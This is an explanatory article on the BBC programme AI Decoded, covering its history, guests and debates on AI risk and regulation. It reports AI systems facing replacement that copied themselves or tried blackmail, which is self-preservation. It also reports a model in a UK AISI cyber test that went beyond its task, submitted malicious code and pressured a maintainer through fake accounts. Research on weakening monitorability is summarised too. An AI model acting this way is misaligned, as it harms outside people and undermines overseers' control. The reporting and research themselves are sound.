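# AI Decoded: the BBC News programme and its coverage of AI policy and safety

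## Origins, format and presenters

AI Decoded is a television programme about artificial intelligence (AI) on BBC News, the news channel of Britain's public broadcaster. It began as a weekly segment of *The Context*, the channel's weekday current affairs programme, and later became a separate half-hour programme. Christian Fraser presents both programmes. In most editions, a small panel of regular experts and outside guests discusses a single subject, such as drones, cancer or copyright, for viewers who need no knowledge of computing.

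The programme has run through the years in which governments first tried to agree on rules for AI. People who study the technology, people who sell it and people who fear it have all appeared on the programme. The public record of what they said is incomplete, consisting of transcripts of a few editions, television listings with short summaries, and pages that presenters and guests have posted online.

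### From segment to programme

The programme's age depends on what counts as its start. In a February 2024 edition, Priya Lakhani, one of its regular experts, said that the segment was launched at the AI summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and AI companies met on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems. Her remark is the only evidence for the date, but it is decent evidence, because she made it on the programme about three months after the summit. The early segments also went out on Thursdays, and 2 November was a Thursday.

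People often date AI Decoded to 2024 instead, perhaps partly because Fraser (2024) calls it "our new programme" in *Technology For Good?*, a page on his own website. Television databases give 27 April 2025 as the start date because they list only the separate programme.

The early segment ran for 12 to 19 minutes. One expert sat with the presenter and went through the week's press stories about AI, much as guests on a news channel review the morning papers. By November 2024 a longer edition had a panel and a filmed report, which is more or less the form the programme has kept. Fraser describes "a half hour weekly appointment on BBC News" above a copyright line of 2024, so the half-hour length may be some months older than the listings suggest. (Or it may not: people update their websites and forget the year at the bottom.)

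The *AI Decoded* entry on TheTVDB, a television database maintained by volunteers, begins with the edition of 27 April 2025, "Can AI Really Understand?". The edition covered the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's argument that a machine could handle language correctly by following rules without understanding any of it. Five weeks earlier, on 22 March 2025, the BBC had ended *Click*, its long-running technology programme. The only evidence found that *AI Decoded* replaced *Click* is the timing and the reporter Marc Cieslak's work on both programmes, and no BBC statement connecting the two has been found.

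The separate programme goes out mainly at weekends. The BBC listings guide Beebs, on its page *AI Decoded*, lists first broadcasts between 3.30 and 6.30 on Saturday mornings in October and November 2025. By June 2026 a new edition was airing at 1.30 on Saturday afternoon, with repeats at 2.30 the next morning and 10.30 the next night. TV Guide's *AI Decoded* lists a further showing at 1.30 a.m. on Thursday 2 July 2026. Few people in Britain watch the news before dawn, so much of the audience probably watches repeats or uses YouTube or the BBC's streaming service, iPlayer. Fraser writes that "millions of viewers" watch on YouTube, though he gives no figures for particular editions.

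It is unclear whether AI Decoded was still on air in late 2026. The latest edition on record went out on 1 August 2026, according to an online film and television database whose entry, *AI Decoded*, counts 38 editions since April 2025 and marks the series as returning. No autumn listing has turned up, but this is weak evidence that the programme ended, since TheTVDB also lists nothing between 5 July and 20 September 2025, and the programme returned after that gap. A gap lasting until December is too long for a summer break, but the listings may not have been updated.

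### What an edition contains

Fraser describes a weekly panel discussion on one theme with the programme's "resident experts". He lists defence, health, climate, trade, generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video), robotics and regulation among the themes so far. He writes that only a small minority of people work on or with AI, and that the programme aims to break down some of the barriers and introduce the audience to new ways of using it. So the makers want viewers to try AI as well as understand it, and that aim is relevant when judging their choice of subjects.

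The edition of 7 June 2025, on education, is fairly typical of the half-hour programme. In the transcript, BBC News' *AI Decoded* (2025), the presenter comes in after the news headlines and introduces the subject with three press stories, a practice kept from the old segment. *Daily Sabah*, a Turkish newspaper, argued that schools must teach the ethics of AI if they are to use it responsibly. *The Guardian* reported that Estonia would give students their own AI accounts from September. Bloomberg warned of a crisis in colleges, where students routinely had AI do their assignments and professors could hardly tell.

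In a filmed report of about six minutes that followed, Stephanie Hare, the programme's regular contributor, tried out an avatar (a talking animated figure) of William Shakespeare at an education trade show in London. The avatar, made by a company called 2wai, drafted her a sonnet about loving AI while doubting the hype. 2wai's chief technology officer said the system sends transcripts of children's questions to the school, so a teacher can see the day after homework, rather than at the exam, what the class has not understood. Hare then demonstrated a virtual tour of an Arctic research station for classes that cannot travel there.

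The rest was studio discussion. Hare sat with Mairéad Pratschke, an adviser on digital education, and Calum Worthy and Gary Shoefield of 2wai. Two of the three outside guests therefore came from the company whose product viewers had just watched. The presenter questioned them one at a time, then returned to the Bloomberg story and after that to the Estonian one.

Hare objected that Britain is closing libraries for lack of money and that many teachers buy school supplies out of their own pay. She likened the avatar to a Ferrari for children who need basics. Shoefield answered that 2wai was making it very affordable, and that avatars speaking 80 languages could help pupils who do not speak the language of the school. On safety, he said that 2wai had met the protections its partner BT asked for and did not depend entirely on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

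Pratschke told viewers not to bother with software that claims to detect AI-written essays, because it wrongly flags students' own work and has discriminated against non-native English speakers. She also described a Harvard physics class in which a custom chatbot served as co-instructor. Engagement and learning rose, which she attributed to a design that followed how the teacher would teach.

Few editions allow this kind of close reading. Transcripts survive of this edition, from June 2025, and of editions from February and November 2024. But iPlayer keeps an edition for only a month or two, and for most of the others the written record is a title and a sentence or two of summary. The June 2025 captions do not name the speakers, and nobody addresses the presenter by name, so it is not certain that Fraser presented that day.

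### The presenters and regular experts

Four people appear repeatedly on the programme. In a February 2026 edition, Fraser was the presenter, Hare the co-host and Cieslak the BBC's AI correspondent, according to *One Survivor's AI Breakthrough Predicts Cancer Years Ahead*, an announcement by the MIT Jameel Clinic, a centre for AI and health at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Fraser is a general news journalist. He reported for the BBC from Paris and the Middle East, and before *The Context* he was Katty Kay's co-presenter on *Beyond 100 Days*, a nightly programme on British and American politics. On AI Decoded, he asks the questions a viewer might ask.

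Hare writes and broadcasts on technology and politics, and wrote *Technology Is Not Neutral* (2022), a short book on the ethics of technology. Her role on the programme seems to have grown. The presenter introduced her as a regular contributor in June 2025, and eight months later she was co-host.

Lakhani, the expert who dated the launch to Bletchley Park, is the only one of the four with her own AI business. She trained as a barrister and then founded Century Tech, which sells AI-based teaching software to schools. Cieslak, the group's specialist reporter, worked on *Click* for many years before he became AI correspondent.

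### Guests

The programme relies on guests for technical authority, some of them eminent. TheTVDB lists Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible, in conversation with the actor and writer Stephen Fry on 8 November 2025. Regina Barzilay of MIT appeared on 7 February 2026 to discuss predicting disease. According to the MIT Jameel Clinic, she turned her research towards prevention because she was diagnosed with breast cancer in 2014, and she and her team built Mirai, a model that estimates a patient's risk of breast cancer within five years. In September 2025, NHS doctors appeared with an AI stethoscope that can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds.

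The list also includes company heads. Connor Leahy, who ran the London company Conjecture, was the guest on 18 October 2025. He works on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by acting against their makers' intentions. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, featured in an edition of 22 November 2025 on whether the AI boom was a bubble. It is unclear from the summary ("We hear from Google CEO Sundar Pichai") whether the programme interviewed him or used a recording. A second edition a week later covered 2wai and an app that makes digital copies of the dead.

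Many of the other guests are writers and journalists. Madhumita Murgia, AI editor of the *Financial Times*, discussed the AI boom, and James Muldoon discussed his book *Love Machines*, about relationships with AI. In the spring of 2026, the podcaster Scott Galloway talked about Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to the description of that edition's video, BBC News' *Is Anthropic the new Dr Frankenstein?* (2026), the model had found thousands of hidden vulnerabilities in widely used software, and Anthropic had judged it too dangerous to release.

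No serving minister, legislator or regulator appears among the known guests. The nearest is Yanis Varoufakis, a former finance minister of Greece, who appeared in January 2026 as a victim of deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, voices or videos of a person), hundreds of which were circulating online. Estonia's education minister, Kristina Kallas, featured in June 2025 only through a quotation from *The Guardian* that the presenter read out. Only seven of TheTVDB's 25 summaries name anybody, so an official may well have sat on a panel without being listed. But if ministers had been regular guests, at least one summary would probably have mentioned it.

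### Subjects of the listed editions

Two more terms help in sorting the titles. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. TheTVDB's 25 editions, from 27 April 2025 to 7 February 2026, fall roughly into these groups:

| Subject | Editions | What they covered |
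|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states, war and drones | 4 | US-China technology race; US-China chip war; drone warfare; drones of the future |
| Industry and new products | 4 | Google's new search; robotics; OpenAI's video generator Sora 2; the AI boom |
| AI safety and calls for binding rules | 3 | Appeal at the United Nations; existential risk (Leahy); Fry and Bengio |
| AGI, superintelligence and machine understanding | 3 | The Chinese room; superintelligence; AGI |
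| Misuse and legal disputes | 3 | Hijacked AI agents; deepfakes; copyright |
| Health | 3 | Doctors; ageing; cancer |
| Work, education and travel | 3 | One edition each |
| Love and grief | 2 | AI companions; digital copies of the dead |

Some of these classifications are debatable, and they affect the count of editions on safety or regulation. A strict count gives three of 25. Including the editions on hijacked agents, deepfakes and copyright raises it to six, and including those on superintelligence and AGI raises it to eight, though the summaries of those last two are about when such systems might arrive and do not mention danger. The three editions in the strict count all fell within six weeks in autumn 2025, beginning with the one on the appeal at the United Nations, in which more than 200 politicians and scientists asked for binding international measures against dangerous uses of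 AI. Fraser counts regulation among the programme's themes, but no listed title names a law, a bill or a regulator.

AI safety probably comes up more often than the programme's titles suggest. In the June 2025 edition titled "AI and the Future of Education", the presenter asked Pratschke whether companies were making safe tools for schools. She called it "a mixed bag" and mentioned a news story from that week about Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which she said had misbehaved "on a fairly grand scale". The presenter asked if she meant hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. Pratschke said she did not mean only those, because research showed that such models can be more persuasive than people, and if they are misaligned, meaning that they behave badly by human standards, "we have to nip that in the bud". The exchange took about a minute.

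The list is also incomplete. It has 25 editions for 42 weekends and dates two of them 5 July 2025, which may be a mistake. If the count of 38 editions by August 2026 is right, at least 13 more followed the last one in the table. The Galloway edition on Claude Mythos would belong under safety or misuse. "The Great AI Gold Rush" (13 June 2026), which was about whether AI was at a tipping point now that the mood had shifted, belongs under industry.

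## The case that advanced AI could escape human control

Connor Leahy made the fullest argument on record for fearing advanced AI in a November 2024 edition of the programme. He discussed systems much more capable than the chatbots of the time, and who would be in charge once they existed. Priya Lakhani disagreed with him on air. Stephanie Hare had rejected a similar view on the programme nine months earlier, for different reasons.

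### Leahy's argument

Leahy defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems. This definition does not require consciousness or understanding, so Searle's Chinese room, the subject of a later edition, does not undermine his argument. A chess program, for example, can win without understanding the game in Searle's sense.

He then compared people with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours. He argued that this difference is most of what separates the two species and has given people enormous power over chimpanzees. He concluded that, in general, the more intelligent party decides the future. Whether chimpanzees survive, for example, depends mostly on what people do with the forests, and chimpanzees have no say in it. He said companies are now racing to build systems more intelligent than people, and nobody knows how to control such systems. If he is right about all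 of this, people could end up in the position chimpanzees are in now.

At about the same time, Leahy, Alfour and three co-authors published *The Compendium*, a long online document for readers with no technical knowledge. It covers some of what a short television discussion has to skip. In their summary, they argue that once AI can do every task that a person can do on a computer, it can also do AI research and help build its own successors, which might take it far beyond human ability. They expect the resulting systems to be dangerous, even without malice, because people would be powerless to stop them. They compare this to the many species that have died out as people spread across the planet, mostly without anyone wishing them harm.

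*The Compendium* also attributes the race to a belief that whoever builds this technology first will gain extreme power. Part of Leahy's explanation for why nobody knows how to control the systems is that AI is "grown, not written", a phrase in the topic list of a Future of Life Institute podcast from the same month, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024). Engineers train a modern AI system on examples, rather than writing rules for how it should behave, and find out afterwards what it does.

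The comparison with chimpanzees is the weakest part of the argument. Elephants have much bigger brains than people, yet people have power over them too. Human power owes a great deal to language, hands and knowledge built up over thousands of years, and a lone person in a forest is no match for a chimpanzee. But Leahy could drop brain size without weakening his argument much, because his definition is about solving problems, and people are better at that.

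The rule that the more intelligent party decides the future also has exceptions. It is a claim about power, and powerful groups sometimes obey weaker ones. Most armies could overthrow the governments they serve, but most never try. Chimpanzees also did not design people, whereas people choose how to train an AI system, test it, and can refuse to release it. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on Leahy's last step. The comparison with chimpanzees is uncomfortably close unless developers can make very capable systems obey as reliably as a good army does.

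Leahy and colleagues admit that nobody has a formal theory of intelligence, and say people must therefore rely on the observed rise in what AI can do. Their forecast is an extrapolation, though so far a good one. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton business school, gave an example of this rise in December 2025, in evidence to the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). Experts had compared AI's work with that of experienced professionals without knowing which was which. They preferred the best model's work about 48% of the time in the summer, and a newer model's more than 70% of the time by December.

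### Whether a machine needs drives

Lakhani objected that machines lack biological drives. People and chimpanzees compete for food, mates and territory because evolution made them want these things. A computer has no such history, so it is fair to ask why it would want to take over anything.

Leahy replied that intelligence and drives are separate. A version of this idea is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. The thesis is a good answer to people who expect a very intelligent machine to be wise and kind, but it does little to address Lakhani's doubt that a machine would have dangerous ambitions. If intelligence and drives are separate, a machine could be brilliant and have no drives at all, so Leahy still had to explain where the drives would come from.

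On a World Economic Forum podcast at Davos in January 2026, Yoshua Bengio gave two explanations for why an AI system might resist shutdown. No surviving record of AI Decoded includes them. The first is that a system needs to keep running to achieve almost any goal people give it, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death. The second is that AI systems first learn by imitating what people have written, and may pick up human drives, including the wish to survive. Bengio said that in experiments, systems facing replacement had hacked other computers to copy themselves, or had tried to blackmail the engineer in charge.

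Leahy's reply meets the objection if either explanation is added. The second holds even if Lakhani's premise is true, since a machine with no biology could still copy the drives of creatures that have it. It is less clear how strong such drives would be. A system booking a flight has only a slight reason to resist being switched off, and developers can train it to accept shutdown. Bengio said only that imitation "might" be a reason.

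In the same edition Leahy dismissed concern for the feelings of AI systems. His argument that AI is dangerous does not require these systems to have feelings, but it does not support his dismissal either. If we cannot infer a system's drives from its intelligence, we presumably cannot infer whether it has feelings, so the question stays open. Bengio was more careful at Davos. He called consciousness an unclear concept that scientists do not know how to test for, and said he was not convinced that AI systems should have moral or legal rights, even if they come to look and speak like us. He wanted people to understand the matter very well before going further.

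### Hare's answer to Yampolskiy

In February 2024 the programme discussed a claim by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, that AI cannot be shown to be controllable. Hare replied that people control AI all the time, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warns of the dangers of AI while building it.

The first answer is true of most AI that people use. Companies adjust, restrict and withdraw their models, and the models do not stop them. But Yampolskiy worries about whether anyone can show in advance that much more capable systems can be controlled. He was clearer on this before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in the session where Mollick also appeared. He rated his concern at eleven on a scale of one to ten, and said that no company had published a peer-reviewed paper, a patent or even a rigorous blog post on how it would control superintelligence.

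Controlling advanced AI may be possible even if nobody has proved it. People rely on many things that nobody has proved safe, but they can usually learn from accidents. Yampolskiy and Leahy both fear an accident that nobody could learn from afterwards, and for that kind of risk it is reasonable to ask for more than a good record so far.

Hare's remark is a fair criticism of Altman. Altman's warnings look like advertising if he doubts them, and his conduct is hard to defend if he believes them. But the remark has no bearing on whether people can control the systems. Leahy could cite the same behaviour as evidence for his side, since one would expect developers in a race to build systems they call dangerous.

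Mollick made a better case for doubt. He told the committee he was more sceptical than Yampolskiy about the development of superintelligence, and put his own concern at four or five. He thought changes to jobs and education needed attention whether or not superintelligence arrived. But he also told the committee "do not let the five discourage you from listening to the 11s", saying he did not need to be right, given the stakes and how many specialists were very worried.

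### Whether control today is evidence about tomorrow

Hare and Yampolskiy disagree about whether control of present AI systems is evidence that more capable ones can be controlled. They could agree on every fact about the AI of 2024 and still disagree about this.

Bengio thinks the good behaviour of present AI systems is poor evidence of how their successors will behave. He compares training an AI system to raising a tiger cub, which may grow into a friendly adult or a dangerous one. Present systems may be easy to control partly because they are not yet good at escaping control. The best reply is that each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, so developers should meet failures while these are still small and fix them before they matter. This only works if failures appear early and people can detect them. Research from 2026 bears on both conditions.

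In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs it acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

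Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then put the model through simulated copies of the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

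This counts against Hare's claim that people control AI all the time. It also weakens Lakhani's objection, because the model seems to have needed no drive beyond the task it was given. Yet it somewhat supports the hope that failures can be caught early. AISI's staff identified the incident, nobody was harmed, and the institute has since tightened the security of its tests.

Developers increasingly use one AI system to monitor another. The monitor reads the other system's actions, and often the reasoning it writes out as it works, so that a harmful step can be blocked in time. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published by AISI on 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make a model possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than the researchers expected. The institute had warned in May that this was likely, and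 has since tracked these properties in tests of leading models before release.

That finding is close to a direct test of Hare's reasoning, and it counts against her. If oversight gets harder as models improve, good control of this year's model is weak evidence about next year's. Control won't necessarily fail, since developers may find other methods and the finding covers many of these properties but not all. Hare was roughly right about the products of 2024, but her answer has held up badly as a forecast.

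### The editions of 2025

AI Decoded returned to these questions several times in 2025. The only records of those editions are the short listings, so the guests' views given here come from other sources.

According to TheTVDB's *AI and Superintelligence* (2025), the first of the two editions dated 5 July ran for 24 minutes. Some experts in it gave a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2047, while others expected it sooner or never. The second edition covered how long it would take to reach AGI. A volunteer added the entry for the first on 9 September, two months after the broadcast, which may explain why the two editions share a date.

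The date matters to the argument about control because Leahy and colleagues suspect too little time is left to solve the problem. Viewers had little reason to be reassured by 2047. In December 2025 Yampolskiy told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that prediction markets put human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, depending on the definition, and he thought superintelligence would probably follow soon after. Mollick told the same committee that forecasters had badly underestimated AI before. In 2022 the best forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and insiders gave it 8%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in 2025.

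According to the BBC News listing, the 27 September edition covered the appeal at the United Nations, whose signatories included ten Nobel laureates and many leading AI researchers. The listing refers to "dangerous uses of AI", which suggests harm done by people with AI, and it is unclear whether the discussion also covered AI that acts against people's wishes. Bengio's remarks at Davos show why someone worried about either danger might want an international agreement. A company in one country could build a powerful system that someone in a second country uses to start a pandemic in a third, so no government can protect its people through national law alone. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union managed to agree on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but he saw very little political will for anything similar on AI. He also said that governments had not yet worked out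 how to check each other's compliance.

Leahy returned on 18 October for "Is AI an Existential Risk?" An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future. The listing describes him as an "AI safety guru" who would explain "the unintended risks, and also benefits, of unregulated artificial intelligence". The word "unintended" fits his view that the danger does not come from malice. The mention of benefits is more surprising, because the summary of *The Compendium* includes none. Perhaps the presenters raised them, or whoever wrote the listing wanted it to sound balanced.

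On 8 November Stephen Fry and Bengio discussed "their shared concerns over the development of advanced AI systems". Fry's concerns probably include superintelligence, since he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building it, as "the most important book I've read for years". The MP Sir Desmond Swayne read the endorsement aloud to the committee that heard Yampolskiy.

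Bengio's position is harder to summarise because it was changing. Two months after the broadcast, Fortune (2026) reported that he had become much more optimistic. His hopes rest on Scientist AI, a project of his non-profit, LawZero. At Davos, he said the aim was a system whose only goal is to answer truthfully. It could estimate the chance that another AI system's next action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was above a limit set by people. Bengio's hope of building an intelligent machine with no desires of its own depends on separating intelligence from drives. Leahy had made the same distinction to Lakhani when arguing that a machine without human drives could still be dangerous.

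Bengio was not sure there would be time to build it, and he worried more about politics, since people could use even a perfectly obedient AI to seize power. He shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Hinton has also grown more worried, but LeCun does not regard today's AI as a catastrophic risk. None of the listings for these editions names a guest who shares LeCun's view.

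## Present misuse and the argument over regulation

Stephanie Hare has argued more often than anyone else on the programme that the pressing problems come from AI systems people already use, and that someone must be held responsible for the harm these systems cause. Examples include deepfake fraud and chatbots that recruit for terrorists. Her view is compatible with Leahy's fear of losing control of much more capable systems, and a government could act on both. But the two concerns lead to different laws, which would compete for Parliament's limited time.

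### Chatbots that imitate extremists

In January 2024 the programme discussed chatbots that imitate extremist groups. The story came from an experiment by Jonathan Hall, a barrister who was then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. According to the BBC's *Urgent need for terrorism AI laws, warns think tank*, Hall talked to several bots on Character.ai, a website where people create chatbots for others to talk to. One called itself a senior leader of Islamic State and tried to recruit him. Hall also made an Osama bin Laden chatbot, which he found boundlessly enthusiastic about terrorism and quickly deleted.

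Hall thought nobody had broken the law, because no human had written the messages. Hare discussed who is responsible when a bot recruits someone. Those who might be responsible include the user who made the bot, the website that hosts it and the company that trained the model behind it. Hall wanted new laws to cover the bots' creators and the websites. Character.ai told the BBC that its terms forbid extremism and that it trains its models to give safe responses.

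Eighteen months later, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) considered who might be held responsible. Hall compared generative AI to a "wicked child", capable of harm but too young to be guilty, so that the law has to find a culpable adult. He thought it might be reasonable to prosecute someone who builds a chatbot specifically to produce terrorist content, or who supplies training data for that purpose. A company that makes a general-purpose model with weak safeguards seemed to him too remote from the eventual harm, like a knife manufacturer. The technology news site DIGIT quoted him as saying that in most cases the link between a developer's conduct and a terrorist offence would be "impossible to prove".

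This leaves a large gap, though few cases have fallen within it. Hall knew of only one in which a chatbot seemed to have discussed planning an attack. Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to the grounds of Windsor Castle to kill the late Queen, had told a chatbot called Sarai of his plan, and it replied that this was "very wise". A court sentenced him to nine years in prison in October 2023. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, the think tank that called for new laws in the BBC's story, said that extremist organisations were making relatively limited use of generative AI. Those judgements date from 2024 and 2025, and the technology has improved a lot since.

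The Labour Party, then in opposition, had promised to make it an offence to train AI to incite violence or radicalise vulnerable people. Hare rightly said that "radicalise" is hard to define in law. Courts have long experience with incitement to violence, but radicalising someone means changing what they believe, and most beliefs are legal, including some very unpleasant ones. A chatbot might radicalise a teenager by persuading him that elections are pointless, but many respectable books have done the same.

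Hall's report supports her on this. He observed that proposals to ban groups for extremism tend to fail because nobody can find a satisfactory definition, whereas the definition of terrorism in the Terrorism Act 2000 has proved workable. His own proposal avoids the word "radicalise". He suggested a ban on creating or possessing programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred, according to *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*, a Press Association report in the John O'Groat Journal. British law already has offences of stirring up hatred, so courts would have existing law to draw on. However, the ban might not cover a bot that urges attacks for purely political reasons.

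Hare would start with national rules, even imperfect ones, although the companies are often foreign and their users are everywhere. Parliament can amend a bad law within a year or two, while an international agreement has to wait for governments that may not even agree on who counts as an extremist. A country that has tried a rule can also tell others how well it worked.

Hare's advice is better suited to regulation than to criminal law, where imperfect drafting can put the wrong person in prison rather than just cost companies money. Hall also warned that Britain could lose talent and innovation if programmers feared committing a terrorist offence by accident.

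Britain has mostly chosen regulation. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to act against illegal content, including terrorist content, and those duties have applied since March 2025. In *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for the House of Commons, Woodhouse (2026) expects the whole Act to be in operation by mid-2027. The Act covers search engines and services where users share material with one another. A website that hosts user-made chatbots fits that description better than a chatbot that a company runs itself.

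In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, according to the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government's approach seems to have prevailed. Its factsheet on the resulting law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), lists a power for the Technology Secretary to bring unregulated chatbots under the Online Safety Act, but not the Lords' broader offence. It is unclear whether ministers have used the power.

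Labour's promised offence of training AI to radicalise people is not on the list either. As Home Secretary, Mahmood (2025) accepted in *Response to the 2023 annual report* that terrorism law is hard to apply to AI developers, and agreed to consider Hall's recommendation as part of wider plans for AI legislation. According to the website of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, Hall's term ended in November 2026 and Rupert Jones now holds the post. Almost three years after the edition, the question Hare raised about responsibility has only a partial answer in British law.

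### The EU's risk levels and the authors' lawsuit

In February 2024 Hare described the European Union's AI Act, which was adopted a few months later. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, which Euronews (2025) says include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. Chatbots and deepfakes carry lighter duties, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and most other software carries hardly any. Hare also described the Act's test environments, where developers can try a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it.

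The Act fits her view that someone must answer for systems in use. It gives separate duties to the company that develops a system and the organisation that uses it, so if software unfairly rejects a job applicant, neither can simply blame the other. Classifying systems by use works less well for a model that can both write poems and sort CVs, so the EU added separate rules for general-purpose models.

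The high-risk duties still do not apply. They were due in August 2026, but the first amendments to the Act postponed them. Those amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes them as an effort to reduce the regulatory burden. Most of the duties are now due on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments also banned more uses of AI, including "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people.

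Other parts of the Act kept to their timetable. According to HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*, the AI Office, which enforces the Act for the European Commission, was due to take on its full role on 2 August 2026, with powers to demand information, order changes and levy fines. But people refused a job or loan by an algorithm have to wait sixteen months longer for the protection Hare described, although she wanted governments to deal with such present harms first.

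Hare also discussed a copyright suit in which a group of authors accused OpenAI of using their books to train its models without permission. Responsibility is much easier to assign here than with the extremist chatbots, because copyright law concerns copying, and the authors know whom to sue if OpenAI copied their books. It is harder to decide whether the American exception for "fair use" covers copying to train a model.

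In April 2025 a judicial panel combined the authors' cases against OpenAI in a New York court. It is unclear whether that court has since ruled on fair use. In a similar case against Anthropic, a California judge found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Existing law can evidently make an AI company pay, though Anthropic paid for how it had obtained the books rather than for training on them.

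### Red teaming and the pace of legislation

Priya Lakhani described an American effort that relied more on testing and shared standards than on law. In February 2024 the US government announced a consortium of about 200 organisations, including the largest AI companies, to work on AI safety. Part of its work was red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Testers might try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a bomb so that its makers can train it to refuse.

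Hall, who calls himself technically ignorant, carried out a crude form of red teaming. His experiment shows the method's appeal, because he found bots that would promote terrorism without needing any special access. But a test that finds nothing does not prove that a system is safe, because the next attacker may be cleverer. Finding a weakness also helps only if somebody fixes it. Membership of the consortium was voluntary and did not require a company to hold back a model that had failed a test.

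The consortium's parent body, the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is unclear whether, in late 2026, the consortium was still doing the work Lakhani described.

Christian Fraser doubted that legislators could keep up with the technology, and events have mostly proved him right. By the time the EU's high-risk duties apply, nearly four years will have passed since Hare explained them to viewers. Both the companies that must comply and the people writing the technical standards, who had fallen behind, needed the extra time. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to a wish to have standards and guidelines ready before the duties begin.

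Britain has been slower still to regulate the most advanced systems. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the government at first told existing regulators to take a light-touch approach to how people use AI and did not regulate its development. The government elected in 2024 promised to fill that gap but had not done so when the paper was published.

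In October 2026, the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower aim of learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Ministers would still have to consult industry and write the detailed rules.

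Fraser's doubt applies less to laws about harm than to laws about technology. Nobody has to amend the law of murder when someone invents a new weapon. Mahmood noted Hall's conclusion that existing law generally covers people who intend to use generative AI for terrorism, although Parliament passed most of that law long before ChatGPT. Legislators fall behind when a law has to describe the technology itself, as the AI Act does, or when a machine does something that only a person can be guilty of.

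### Small firms and systemic risk

Lakhani and Connor Leahy had the programme's main dispute over regulation in November 2024. Lakhani argued that compliance guidance drawn up in Denmark could burden small firms. Leahy replied that there is now a trade-off between growth and systemic risk, meaning the risk of a failure that spreads far beyond the company that caused it. He gave the bad debt of 2008 as an example.

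Lakhani is right that compliance is a bigger burden for small companies. Much of the cost is fixed, since a firm of twenty people has to understand the same rules as a firm of twenty thousand, with far fewer lawyers. Strict rules can even protect large companies by keeping smaller rivals out. As the founder of an educational software company, Lakhani knows these costs better than most people who discuss them on television. She also has an interest in keeping them low, especially because the EU counts some educational uses of AI as high-risk.

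It is odd that she complains about guidance, though. The law creates the duties, and good guidance should make them cheaper to meet because firms don't each have to work out what the law requires. Her worry makes more sense if the guidance goes beyond the law, or if customers come to expect every supplier to follow a procedure that only a large company can afford. The EU's later delay suggests that the lack of guidance was also a burden.

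Leahy's example shows why growth can be a poor guide. Before 2008, banks lent to people who were unlikely to repay, then sold many of the loans to investors. For several years this looked like prosperity. When the borrowers defaulted, the losses reached people around the world who had neither lent nor borrowed the money. Similarly, a company that releases an unsafe AI system may keep the profit while everyone else shares the danger, which won't appear in the company's accounts or in national growth figures until something goes wrong.

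He is right about that incentive, but 2008 is an awkward example for someone who wants more regulation. Banks were already among the most heavily regulated businesses in the world, and the rules failed to prevent the crisis. The comparison also doesn't show how large the risk from AI is. To establish that, Leahy needs his separate argument that nobody knows how to control very capable systems, and a viewer who rejects that argument has little reason to give up much growth.

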